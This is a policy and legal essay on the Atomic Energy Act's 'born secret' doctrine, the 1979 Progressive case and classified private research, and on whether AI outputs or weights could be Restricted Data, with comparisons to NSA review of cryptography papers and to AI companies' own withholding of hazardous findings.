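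| Communicating Restricted Data | Reason to believe that someone will use the data in that way | 10 years, a $50,000 fine, or both |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | The same as for communicating with that intent |
| Disclosure by current or former government staff, contractors or licensees | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are restricted and the recipient is not authorized | A $12,500 fine |

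The Act doesn't punish people merely for possessing Restricted Data. In 1980, Energy Department officials told Congress that private citizens may hold it, and called any requirement to submit private work for review a particularly complex problem. So someone can legally work out a bomb design at home, but could commit a crime by describing it to a friend.

If someone is "about to" violate the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. When the target is a publisher, the injunction is a prior restraint, a legal order that stops publication before it happens. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech.

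### Did Congress mean to include private ideas?

The Act doesn't contain the words "born secret" or "born classified." As Quist points out, it also doesn't state that Restricted Data are classified. That follows only from its rules for declassifying them. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, wrote a history of the concept for the House Committee on Government Operations. He found that the Atomic Energy Commission had relied on the doctrine throughout its existence but almost never used the phrase.

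For most of that time the Commission avoided testing its power over private work. In 1947 the Attorney General advised that Congress had probably meant to cover private work, but adding words such as "whatever the source or origin" would remove any doubt. The Commission passed this advice to Congress, which did nothing. In the 1960s the Commission's staff drafted a regulation that openly claimed authority over private data. A Justice Department lawyer, Wayne Barrett, doubted that Congress would have taken such a drastic step without saying so. The New York City Bar Association called the definition "fragile support" for limiting private citizens' rights.

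After five years of redrafting, the Commission still hadn't issued the regulation. It went back to signing contracts in which companies accepted secrecy rules without payment. It would have had much less need for these contracts if it had been sure of its authority over private research.

Some evidence supports the broad reading. In 1946 the Secretary of War told senators that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on military information that private persons had discovered. The senators were looking for such gaps, and "all data" would close this one. But Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the House committee reprinted, found considerable evidence that Congress was thinking of information the government owned and controlled. She argued that courts should not read an ambiguous law in a way that may violate the Constitution unless Congress has clearly asked for that reading.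 Her view seems better, since this law can make a citizen's own idea a secret.

### The Progressive case

The doctrine's one major court test came in 1979. It concerned an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, written for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, by Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training. Morland had read published material, much of it by government scientists, and had interviewed several government scientists. He wanted to show that secrecy gave the public a false sense of security.

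On February 27 the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

Morland said that everything in the article was already public. The government conceded that some of it was, but argued that the danger lay in bringing together concepts that nobody had published together. An example with invented numbers shows why this argument has some force. Suppose the open literature contains 20 plausible ideas about a device, and a working design needs a particular four of them. There are 4,845 ways to choose four ideas from 20, so an author who names the right four rules out the other 4,844 combinations, even if none of the four ideas is new.

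Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted much of this. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". His example was a team of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, a mistake that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

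Warren granted that more countries would probably get the bomb eventually, but thought delaying them could still matter greatly. In terms of the earlier calculation, he was describing a hazard that has no fix.

He then had to explain why this case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing them. Warren gave three reasons:

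- The Pentagon Papers were historical, and the main harm the government had shown was embarrassment.
- Morland's article contained technical information about a weapon.
- The Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited communicating such information, and no comparable law had covered the Papers.

Warren based his decision on a "disparity of risk". He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a mistaken ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear annihilation. He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. After offering both sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and journalists, he issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. As far as he knew, it was the first of its kind in American history.

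If courts weigh risks this way, almost any speech loses when the possible harm is large enough, however unlikely. Two justices in the Pentagon Papers case had wanted proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren found that the article met this standard because it would speed up other countries' weapons programs. But he also said those programs would still need years of industrial work, so the harm is hard to call immediate.

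### How the secret came out

The injunction lasted less than six months. In August, Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who had followed the case, sent three members of Congress and several newspapers an 18-page letter with substantially the same information. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley on September 15. The next day a different newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter. On September 17 the government announced it was giving up.

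The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 without ruling on the case (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November (Parker, 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*).

Hansen's letter is weaker evidence than it seems for the magazine's claim that outsiders could work out the design. By August, after months of litigation, anyone following the case knew that there was something to find and that Morland had found it. The Secretary of Defense had even sworn in a public court document that the article correctly described, in general, how the bomb worked. Government weapons experts were normally forbidden to confirm or deny such articles, and if officials had answered Morland with their usual "no comment", most readers could not have told whether he was right.

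The Energy Department also used its power to classify information in ways that had little to do with bombs. Four scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that officials had released classified information during the case. The department classified their letter and did not release it until the day before a congressional hearing on the subject, even though a national publication had already printed it in full.

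### What the case left undecided

In September 1980 the two sides settled. The government agreed not to prosecute anyone, and the court unsealed about 95 percent of the secret evidence. The magazine had spent about $250,000 on its defense. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record, but no higher court reviewed them, and other judges don't have to follow them.

Warren held that publishing in a magazine counts as communicating, and that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad. He never directly addressed the born-classified concept. He also did not settle whether a combination of entirely public facts can be Restricted Data, because he concluded that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources. Lawyers can still argue both points and the constitutional question.

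The Energy Department told the House Committee on Government Operations that the Act had been an effective tool in court, even though the information was now public. When Representative Paul McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, one of the department's lawyers, whether the real weapon was the threat of using the law, Fygi said that might "very well be true". On that view, an untested law is more useful to the government than a tested one, because an author who can't predict the outcome has good reason to give in. In 1950, *Scientific American* gave in when the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, who gave evidence for the government against Morland in 1979. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

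### Private research that the government classified

Morland wrote about a design the government already had. The doctrine also covers new inventions by private companies, and most known cases of this involve enriching uranium, the step that makes it usable in a bomb.

In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which could enrich uranium in small plants that are easy to hide. The Atomic Energy Commission extended its secrecy rules to their work whether or not they wanted access to government data. Later in the decade the commission asked four companies to stop, and they did.

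KMS Industries, a Michigan company, told the Commission in 1969 that it was studying how to start nuclear fusion with lasers. The work was meant to produce energy but could also help weapon designers. The government placed a secrecy order on a related patent application for fuel pellets in October 1970 and lifted it four years later.

A more recent case is SILEX, a process for separating isotopes with lasers. The Energy Department's 1998 regulations require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally, and in writing, before the department treats private information as Restricted Data. On June 26, 2001, the Secretary made the first such decision, classifying parts of SILEX. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, had called SILEX the only case of its kind, but corrected this after officials recalled KMS and another laser enrichment process.

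The 1998 rule makes the doctrine milder in practice. If private information is secret from birth, the Secretary's signature only confirms that it is already secret. But an inventor can hardly obey a secrecy rule without knowing that it applies, so the signature works much like an ordinary decision to classify. It also gives the inventor a named official with whom to dispute the decision.

### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

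Zhang and Henderson, who study law and AI at Princeton, base their argument on the *Progressive* case. The Act defines Restricted Data by subject, regardless of whether a physicist, a journalist or a program produced it. A language model learns from a lot of public text and combines it on request, rather as Morland did. They conclude that if a model's answer explains how to build a nuclear bomb, it may well communicate Restricted Data, and they see a high chance of liability even if every source was public. They also think the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs.

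The chance of liability looks lower than that. The argument relies on one preliminary ruling, and Warren's finding that some of Morland's concepts were new makes that ruling a poor precedent for an answer that only rearranges published facts. The magazine's lawyers had a better precedent on that point in the case of Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany. A federal appeals court overturned his espionage conviction in 1945 because the information came from sources that anyone could lawfully consult. The case concerned a different law, but one with similar wording about injuring the United States.

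The doctrine fits better when a model works out something that isn't public. Zhang and Henderson cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. They say the government classified his work. They expected the danger to grow as models approached the level of a physics student, which the best models have since passed. A model reconstructing an existing warhead design would resemble Morland's case. A model inventing a cheaper way to enrich uranium would be closer to the SILEX case, and the model's developer might not recognize that the result was sensitive.

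The doctrine is harder to apply to AI models because a model can produce a confident, detailed bomb design that would never work. The words "all data" don't clearly exclude false data, but a wrong design helps nobody build a weapon. A developer usually can't tell which parts of a design are right, and an official who identified them would be confirming a secret.

### Could the weights be born secret?

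Zhang and Henderson distinguish between models that a company keeps on its own servers and models whose weights anyone can download. A company can filter what its servers send out. If the filter works, only the blocked answers would be Restricted Data, and the model itself might not be. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they download. If the weights contain nuclear secrets in a form that people can retrieve, Zhang and Henderson suggest that the model, or the part that holds the secrets, may have been born secret when training put them there.

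The Act's wording could cover some model weights, because it applies to any document or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. Weights that reliably reproduce a secret document seem to incorporate it, much as a compressed file would. The case is weaker for a model that was never trained on the secret but can derive it from general physics. Such a model resembles a capable physicist, and nobody thinks a physicist's education is Restricted Data just because it is enough to work out how to build a bomb.

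No one can reliably identify the weights that store a particular fact, so a court could not easily order a company to delete only those weights, the way Warren ordered *The Progressive* to leave out certain passages. In practice, the choice would often be between releasing the whole model and withholding it.

### Who communicates, and with what intent?

The Act punishes whoever "communicates, transmits, or discloses" Restricted Data. A program can't be a defendant, so the government would have to show that a person or company did one of these things. That is fairly easy for a chatbot, because the company's servers send the answer to the user. If someone downloads a model and runs it at home, the company doesn't send the answer, so the government would have to argue that the company transmitted the secret when it released the weights.

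Intent is a bigger obstacle. Even the less serious offense requires reason to believe that someone *will* use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A company that releases a general chatbot doesn't know what the chatbot will say about warheads, or to whom. Zhang and Henderson answer that Warren largely inferred this state of mind from the danger of the information, and that AI companies have publicly warned of such dangers. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that models were substantially closer to posing real risks in several fields, including nuclear weapons.

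Treating such warnings as evidence of guilt would be a mistake. A forecast about future models in general doesn't show that a developer knew a particular answer contained a secret. Treating it as if it did would also punish companies that test and warn, and favor those that don't test. Officials had told the magazine's editors, weeks before the injunction, that specific passages were Restricted Data. A developer who received a similar notice about a model and released it anyway would be in a much weaker position.

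The government is more likely to seek an injunction than to prosecute, because an injunction requires less proof. To convict someone, the government must prove the required state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. According to McCloskey, the FBI and the Justice Department had little hope in 1980 of proving this against private citizens. For a preliminary injunction, the government needs to show only a reasonable likelihood of success and irreparable harm.

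Government contractors face an additional risk because they can be convicted of disclosing restricted data even if they didn't intend to injure anyone. They need only have known, or had reason to believe, that the data were restricted and the recipient was unauthorized. The rule's wording covers contractors of any federal agency, so it might apply to an AI company whose contract has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The penalty is only a fine, but a conviction could cost the company far more in lost contracts.

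### Free speech

A developer could argue that an order against a model is an unconstitutional prior restraint. Cheh objected to the Act mainly because it restricts harmless and dangerous information alike, which discourages legitimate debate about nuclear policy. She also doubted that publishing a bomb design is the same as handing over a bomb. An AI company could make both arguments.

The company would probably have a weaker case than Morland on one point. His article made a political argument about secrecy, and he said the technical details were part of it. A chatbot's answer to a question about warhead design usually contains no argument that would be weakened by deleting the details. Courts also have not settled how far the Constitution protects a model's outputs or weights.

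The company's case could be stronger on the scope of the order. Warren found his order tolerable partly because it affected only the technical portions of one article. An order against releasing a model's weights would also block every lawful use of the model, from translation to medical research. A court that wanted a narrow remedy might instead require filters, but these would be practical only for a model on the company's servers.

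The Act might also limit how states can regulate AI. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass deaths from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that their models helped create, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that the federal Act may already bar states from regulating the nuclear part.

### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

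Testing AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons brings developers directly into the government's system of secrecy. An evaluator has to know a weapons secret to tell whether a model can reveal it, and most AI researchers have neither the clearance nor the data. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has both.

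Anthropic began a formal partnership with the NNSA in February 2024. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, it said it did not run its own nuclear evaluations or publish the agency's results. To protect sensitive nuclear information, the NNSA gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic therefore saw less of these tests than the public saw of its biology tests, and had to improve its safeguards without reading the most worrying answers alongside an expert's notes.

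The two organizations found a partial way around this. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying nuclear conversation from an ordinary one about power stations or medical isotopes, and kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's engineers to use it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, which it described publicly in August 2025. The agency could therefore tell Anthropic what to block without revealing the secrets behind that judgment.

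OpenAI took a different approach in its December 2024 system card for o1. It tested the model with unclassified questions and published the scores. OpenAI said that its lack of access to classified information and Restricted Data limited its ability to assess certain steps in developing a weapon, and that a comprehensive assessment would require working with the Energy Department. A reassuring score on such a test shows mainly how the model handles public information, not the nonpublic information that the doctrine chiefly covers.

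This arrangement depends on personal contact between officials and a few large companies. Zhang and Henderson doubt that it can serve smaller developers, who may soon build models with similar abilities but lack those contacts. They want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises a nuclear secrecy question and a clear procedure for having it tested. They would start with downloadable models and systems that can do scientific research on their own. They also ask whether controlling information is still the right tool if software available to ordinary people can work out the secrets. A bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and governments can guard those materials even after a design becomes public.

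## How does company withholding compare with born secret?

An AI company that withholds a test result and an official who treats a bomb design as Restricted Data both act because they expect publication to help someone do harm, but they have very different powers and duties.

| Feature | Company withholding | Born secret |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers secrecy | Staff judge that a particular detail is hazardous | The information falls under a subject named in the Atomic Energy Act |
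| Who must keep the secret | The company, and the staff and reviewers who agreed to confidentiality | Everyone, on the government's reading, including people who work it out themselves |
| Penalty for disclosure | Usually dismissal, a lawsuit or loss of access | Up to life in prison |
| Duration | Until the company changes its mind | Until officials release it |
| Route to release | The company decides, sometimes on a published timetable | Officials must find that release poses no undue risk |
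| Appeal | None for readers | An author can fight an injunction or a prosecution in court |
| Who may see the full record | Employees, chosen reviewers such as METR, and regulators under some laws | People the government has cleared |

### Rivals and independent discovery

A company's decision to withhold doesn't stop anyone else from publishing. OpenAI could not prevent two students from releasing a copy of GPT-2, whereas a born-secret law would have applied to the students too.

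The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, was once in OpenAI's position. It could keep its own work secret, but no born-secret law covered codes, so it had no clear power over others who came up with the same idea. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles behind modern encryption. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency regarded their technique as classified, although it acknowledged that they had never seen classified material. Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to prevent publication.

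Even an American born-secret law does little to stop a researcher who makes the same discovery abroad. This is less serious for nuclear weapons because a foreign group with a good design still has to obtain the uranium.

### Scarce materials

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) makes the fullest case for treating AI research like nuclear research. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They compare computer chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science, but concede that the comparison may fail because AI developers, unlike nuclear engineers, may not need materials that the public can't get.

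The comparison works best for training methods. Someone who steals a frontier model's training method still needs a data center to use it, at least until better chips and algorithms make one unnecessary. The comparison works less well for most findings that companies withhold as hazardous. Anyone with an account can use a jailbreak, and some software exploits require only a laptop. Instructions for growing a pathogen fall in between, because the reader also needs laboratory supplies and skill.

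A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters that a weapon also requires scarce materials. Suppose a secret has a 30 percent chance of leaking to a hostile group within ten years. If the secret is a bomb design, and a group with the design has a 5 percent chance of getting enough enriched uranium, the chance of a bomb is 1.5 percent. If it is a jailbreak that needs no materials, the chance of misuse is 30 percent. Secrecy is more valuable for the jailbreak because there is no other barrier, but a single leak is also enough to make misuse possible.

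Mark and Scher observe that there have been no widely publicized reports of a non-state group with a nuclear weapon, and suggest that born secrecy may have helped indirectly. But governments were also guarding uranium and plutonium throughout, so we can't tell from the nuclear record how much secrecy helped, if at all.

### Secrecy that lapses and secrecy that lingers

A company can quickly end its own secrecy. This helps when it has overestimated a danger, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-2, but it is a weakness when the danger is lasting. If a company withholds its experts' plans for biological attacks under a voluntary policy, new managers who see no harm in the plans could still publish them.

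Government secrecy tends to fail in the opposite direction, by continuing without review. A 1980 study by the House Committee on Government Operations documented this in the Invention Secrecy Act, under which the Patent Office orders inventors to keep an idea secret whenever a defense agency asks. The Act, passed in 1951, let orders stand without review until six months after the end of the national emergency that President Truman had declared in December 1950. That provision stayed in effect until March 1979, and for most of that time between 4,100 and 6,100 orders were in force.

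One secrecy order covered a patent application for magnetic tiles that absorb radar. By 1970 the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap tiles, which only a blast furnace could destroy, and the residue would have made the furnace classified too. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order lasted until February 1975.

Inventors had little practical recourse. The committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Defense agencies had requested more than 41,000 orders over 40 years, but inventors had filed only 29 claims for compensation since 1945. The right of appeal in the table may therefore be less useful than it appears, although readers of a redacted system card have even less recourse.

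Companies can also tighten their secrecy more easily than the government can. Once officials move information from Restricted Data to a less protected category, Formerly Restricted Data, they can't move it back without a change to the Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*. Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress for that change because the less protected category contained sensitive design information. The House approved it in its 2012 defense bill (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). A company that changes its mind about an unpublished document can restrict access again.

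### Penalties in practice

The penalties differ less in practice than in the table. Mark and Scher report that prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are very rare. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008, had shared roughly 150 documents that included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act. A trial can reveal more secrets than the leak did, so officials often prefer to handle leaks through administrative sanctions, much as a company would.

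The threat of prison still matters most to people outside any institution. A company can fire an employee who leaks, but it has no similar power over a graduate student who discovers the same thing independently.

### Do they share a presumption of secrecy?

Company withholding and born secret can both place the burden of justifying release on whoever wants to publish. Restricted Data stay secret until officials declassify them, and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, wants high confidence that sharing a biological test result more widely will not create a hazard.

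Read literally, the Forum's rule is stricter than the Act's, because the Act lets officials accept a small risk. An information hazard is itself a risk, so a company that had to be highly confident of creating none could publish hardly any technical detail.

However, the Forum lists most kinds of information as public by default, whereas the Atomic Energy Act has no such list of harmless details. The Forum's approach therefore resembles born secret mainly in its two restricted tiers, where information stays hidden by default. Even in those tiers, a member company can ignore the Forum and publish.

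### How the NSA came to review cryptography papers

In the late 1970s the NSA sought to control private research on cryptography, and ended up with an arrangement partway between company withholding and born secret. The dispute began in July 1977, when Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that cryptography papers at its upcoming symposium at Cornell University might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only a home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress academic work.

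The symposium went ahead. Hellman presented his students' papers because a long court case would have been harder on a student than on a tenured professor. The following year the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, then withdrew the order after protests.

Inman first wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act. According to the NSA's history, as Corrigan-Gibbs relates, the bill was "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer military limits on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might affect academic freedom. The Justice Department had also concluded in 1978 that using the arms export rules to restrain private cryptography research in advance was unconstitutional.

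Inman then turned to the American Council on Education, which in 1980 convened a nine-member study group that included the NSA's general counsel. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains that the group considered compulsory review and rejected it. The members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system, which they designed as follows:

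1. Authors send a paper to the NSA at the same time as they send it to a journal.
2. The NSA returns it promptly and explains any changes, cuts or delays it wants, as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. Neither the author nor the journal has to take part or accept the result.

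Davida, a member, dissented. He thought it would be hard to tell basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real code systems, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

### Did the review work?

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It saw a security problem in two of them, and Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with the solution in both cases.

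Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, called the system a failure because researchers were largely ignoring it and the NSA was threatening to enforce stricter laws. That judgment seems too harsh, because the number of papers suggests that researchers were not ignoring the system. Wallerstein put the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 papers in roughly two years would be more than a fifth of the total, though far from full coverage.

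Later accounts of the review are more favorable. A report from the computing society ACM (1994) found that the NSA had made few requests, mostly for minor changes, though some authors had agreed not to publish. It found no long-term chilling effect on research, and neither did the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). However, papers that nobody wrote would be hard to count. The NSA also had influence beyond the review, since it reviewed grant applications and helped to set national encryption standards. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that it pressed IBM to shorten the key in one widely used standard from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56, which cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 256.

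Sources disagree about when the review ended. Inman recalled that it operated for a decade and then "fell apart" because cryptography had gained so many uses, but the National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996. Both could be right if the procedure remained available but fewer researchers used it.

### What the cryptography review implies for AI

Wallerstein doubted the model would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. The agency reviewing their papers used cryptography itself and understood it thoroughly, and problem papers were rare. AI research as a whole is spread across hundreds of organizations.

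This kind of review fits dangerous capability evaluations better. Only a few companies test the most capable models, so a government reviewer with expertise in biology or cyberattacks could read nearly every report before publication. The five-member panel is also worth copying, because most of its members came from outside the agency that wanted the secrecy. An AI version would need to hear complaints that a report reveals too little as well as complaints that it reveals too much. The NSA was looking for papers that revealed too much, while METR, when it reviews a company's redactions, mostly checks for the opposite problem.

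A voluntary system also needs clear rules. Before the 1977 dispute, Hellman had tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but its staff would not tell him which areas to avoid. Pierce describes an American press code from 1941 that identified narrow types of military information and that the press generally followed. An earlier voluntary system, from the First World War, largely failed because publications that hadn't joined printed the information. AI researchers would probably respond better to a short list of things to withhold, such as working attack code or the missing steps in a pathogen protocol, than to a request to be careful with anything hazardous.

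The NSA worried most that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a breakthrough would slip past the reviewers. Voluntary review can't rule this out, and it is likely to work least well on the papers that matter most, because researchers who expect the reviewers to object have the most reason not to submit their work.

Inman's fears about codes also turned out to be exaggerated, at least in their timing. He later said that foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he expected, so the damage to American intelligence was less dramatic. In hindsight, he said, he would have been more interested in how quickly the researchers could produce systems to protect private and government information. The research he had seen as a hazard was also useful for defense. The same is true of much AI security work, and a reviewer whose job is to prevent harm may notice only the hazard.

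In the 2011 and 2012 dispute over papers on H5N1 influenza, an advisory board asked for methods to be removed, then reversed its position, and the papers appeared in full. The board could still change its mind because it had started with redaction. But a request for redaction can also create an attention hazard, because readers can learn from it which parts of the work the experts feared. An AI company that expects to restore a redacted passage later should therefore avoid describing the danger more precisely than it needs to.

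### The case for a statutory AI secret

Mark and Scher want the government to be able to classify AI research even when private researchers produce it. Certain agencies would get authority over particular kinds of research, and publishing classified research would have consequences like those for publishing other classified information. They call this sound policy, although they say they don't specifically endorse making it a priority. They argue that governments usually regulate a technology after a disaster, which may be too late for an AI system more intelligent than people. They also argue that secrecy would keep important methods from malicious groups and rival countries.

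Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues make another argument in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, though they use it to recommend voluntary policies inside AI companies. Even if 90 percent of the groups building advanced AI are careful, the least careful 10 percent may be the most likely to build and release a powerful model, and open publication gives them the careful groups' discoveries. Voluntary withholding helps with this. A statute could also stop a careless group from publishing its own discoveries, which voluntary withholding doesn't do.

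A statutory category would also apply at once, while Mark and Scher calculate that an ordinary agency rule could take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft it and answer comments. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposal, public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days, and a second review can take another 90. Mark and Scher expect AI methods to change faster than that, so they want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. The exemption would speed up decisions but remove chances for outsiders to object.

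### The case against

The first obstacle is legal. Mark and Scher think existing law gives no agency the power to classify AI research broadly, so Congress would have to grant it explicitly. Enforcement would then probably count as a prior restraint, and the government would have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In the *Progressive* case, the government could cite the known power of the hydrogen bomb, but Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

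They expect courts to give stronger protection to algorithms that people write and discuss than to model weights, which mainly instruct a machine. Congress might therefore find it easier to block the release of a model than the paper describing it. That may be appropriate for preventing misuse by amateurs, because unskilled people gain more from a finished model than from a paper. Mark and Scher would require government approval before companies release models. If courts treated this requirement as a limit on speech, it would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Born secrecy offers researchers none of these protections at the start.

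A born-secret category for AI would also be hard to define. The Atomic Energy Act covers three subjects that most people never need to discuss. But a method that makes training 10 percent cheaper helps with translation, medicine and weapons research. A law covering "all data" on efficient training would put much of the software industry under secrecy rules. A narrower law could cover only instructions for making weapons, but those are dangerous whether a model or a person writes them, so there would be little reason to define the category by AI.

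Secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI research than for nuclear secrets. Mark and Scher cite Jack Teixeira, whose leak of top secret documents spread through online chat rooms in 2023, despite the clearances and criminal penalties that protect such material. AI researchers can share their findings and start building on them from personal computers. Mark and Scher conclude that secrecy would be extremely difficult to monitor without a robust classification scheme, but the same facts suggest that information would leak even with one.

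The National Research Council cites a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study that concluded "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually harm American security. Zhang and Henderson also question whether controlling information is still the right tool.

A born-secret category would also hide the evidence that people need to challenge it. When a company withholds a finding today, an independent researcher may make the same discovery and publish it, which can show outsiders that the company was too cautious or too complacent. Under a born-secret rule, that researcher could face prosecution for showing that the secret was harmless. Congress could reduce this problem by limiting the category to a few specific kinds of information, ending each restriction after a fixed period unless officials renewed it, and letting independent researchers appeal to a panel that the classifying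 agency doesn't control.

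## Who decides what counts as hazardous?

Congress decided in advance which nuclear subjects were secret. AI has no comparable list, so someone has to judge each finding. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) named several possible judges, including the research team, its institution, an independent board, a government and an international organization. She thought the right judge might depend on the type of harm. The candidates differ in what they know, what they gain from secrecy or openness, and who can overrule them.

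### Authors and companies

Researchers usually understand their own findings best. Someone who spent three months developing an attack knows which steps were hard and which a novice could guess. But researchers rarely know what criminals already have, or how many other teams are close to the same result. Their careers also depend on publishing, which gives them a reason to judge their own work safe. An employer can order its staff to wait, but almost nobody has that authority over an independent researcher, and details can't be withheld once they are published.

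Authors can also change their minds for reasons that have little to do with the finding. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He was right about the physics, but he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, which he had no way to check when he made his decision.

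A company knows its own model, its unpublished test results and how customers use the product. It can benefit from secrecy, which protects its methods and hides its mistakes, but also from openness, which can win trust and customers. It also judges what outsiders find wrong with its products, even though it has a stake in the outcome. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that the developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act.

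To counter self-serving secrecy, Crootof proposes that researchers say what a system can do and why they are withholding part of it, so that others can criticize weak excuses. This works when the reason is specific. If a company says it removed a passage for naming a pathogen, a biologist can at least ask whether the name matters, but critics can't evaluate an explanation that says only "security".

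### Industry bodies, conferences and journals

An industry body can pool its members' knowledge and set a common rule, so that no company loses business by being more careful than its rivals. But all the members benefit from a lenient rule, and the body usually can't force any of them to follow a strict one. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says thresholds for extreme cyber risk are "inherently difficult" to set. An ability that looks advanced today may soon be a routine part of defense.

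In March 2019, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner where guests acted as review panels for an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, such as a system that generates video or finds software flaws, including its paper, code, training data and trained model. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the panels repeatedly discussed timing. Other laboratories would probably publish similar work within months or years, so asking what defenders could do with a delay seemed more realistic than asking whether to suppress a result for good.

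A survey of 20 researchers afterward, which the organizers called unscientific, found them divided. Some thought openness was best in almost every case, some wanted a review before publication, and some preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field was going to restrict publication, its laboratories should follow a common procedure instead of each designing its own.

Many participants thought it was easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it. The manager or funder who approves a project would then help decide what is hazardous, before there is any finding to withhold.

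Conferences and journals review the work last. Their reviewers know the science but often know little about weapons or criminal markets, and publishing a striking paper brings the conference or journal prestige. If a conference rejects a paper, its author can post it online the same day. Crootof mentions proposals to use peer review to make authors think about possible harms. This may change researchers' habits even if reviewers never reject a paper because of its possible harms. Review also adds risk, because anyone who reads a dangerous paper could leak it.

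### Evaluators and governments

Independent evaluators often test models from several companies, so they can tell whether a result is unusual. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 model releases, and Gray Swan publishes the results but withholds the test items to keep the tests usable. Evaluators have conflicting incentives because they attract more attention and work when people take AI dangers seriously, but they also need companies to give them access. A company with redaction rights can still overrule their decisions about what to publish.

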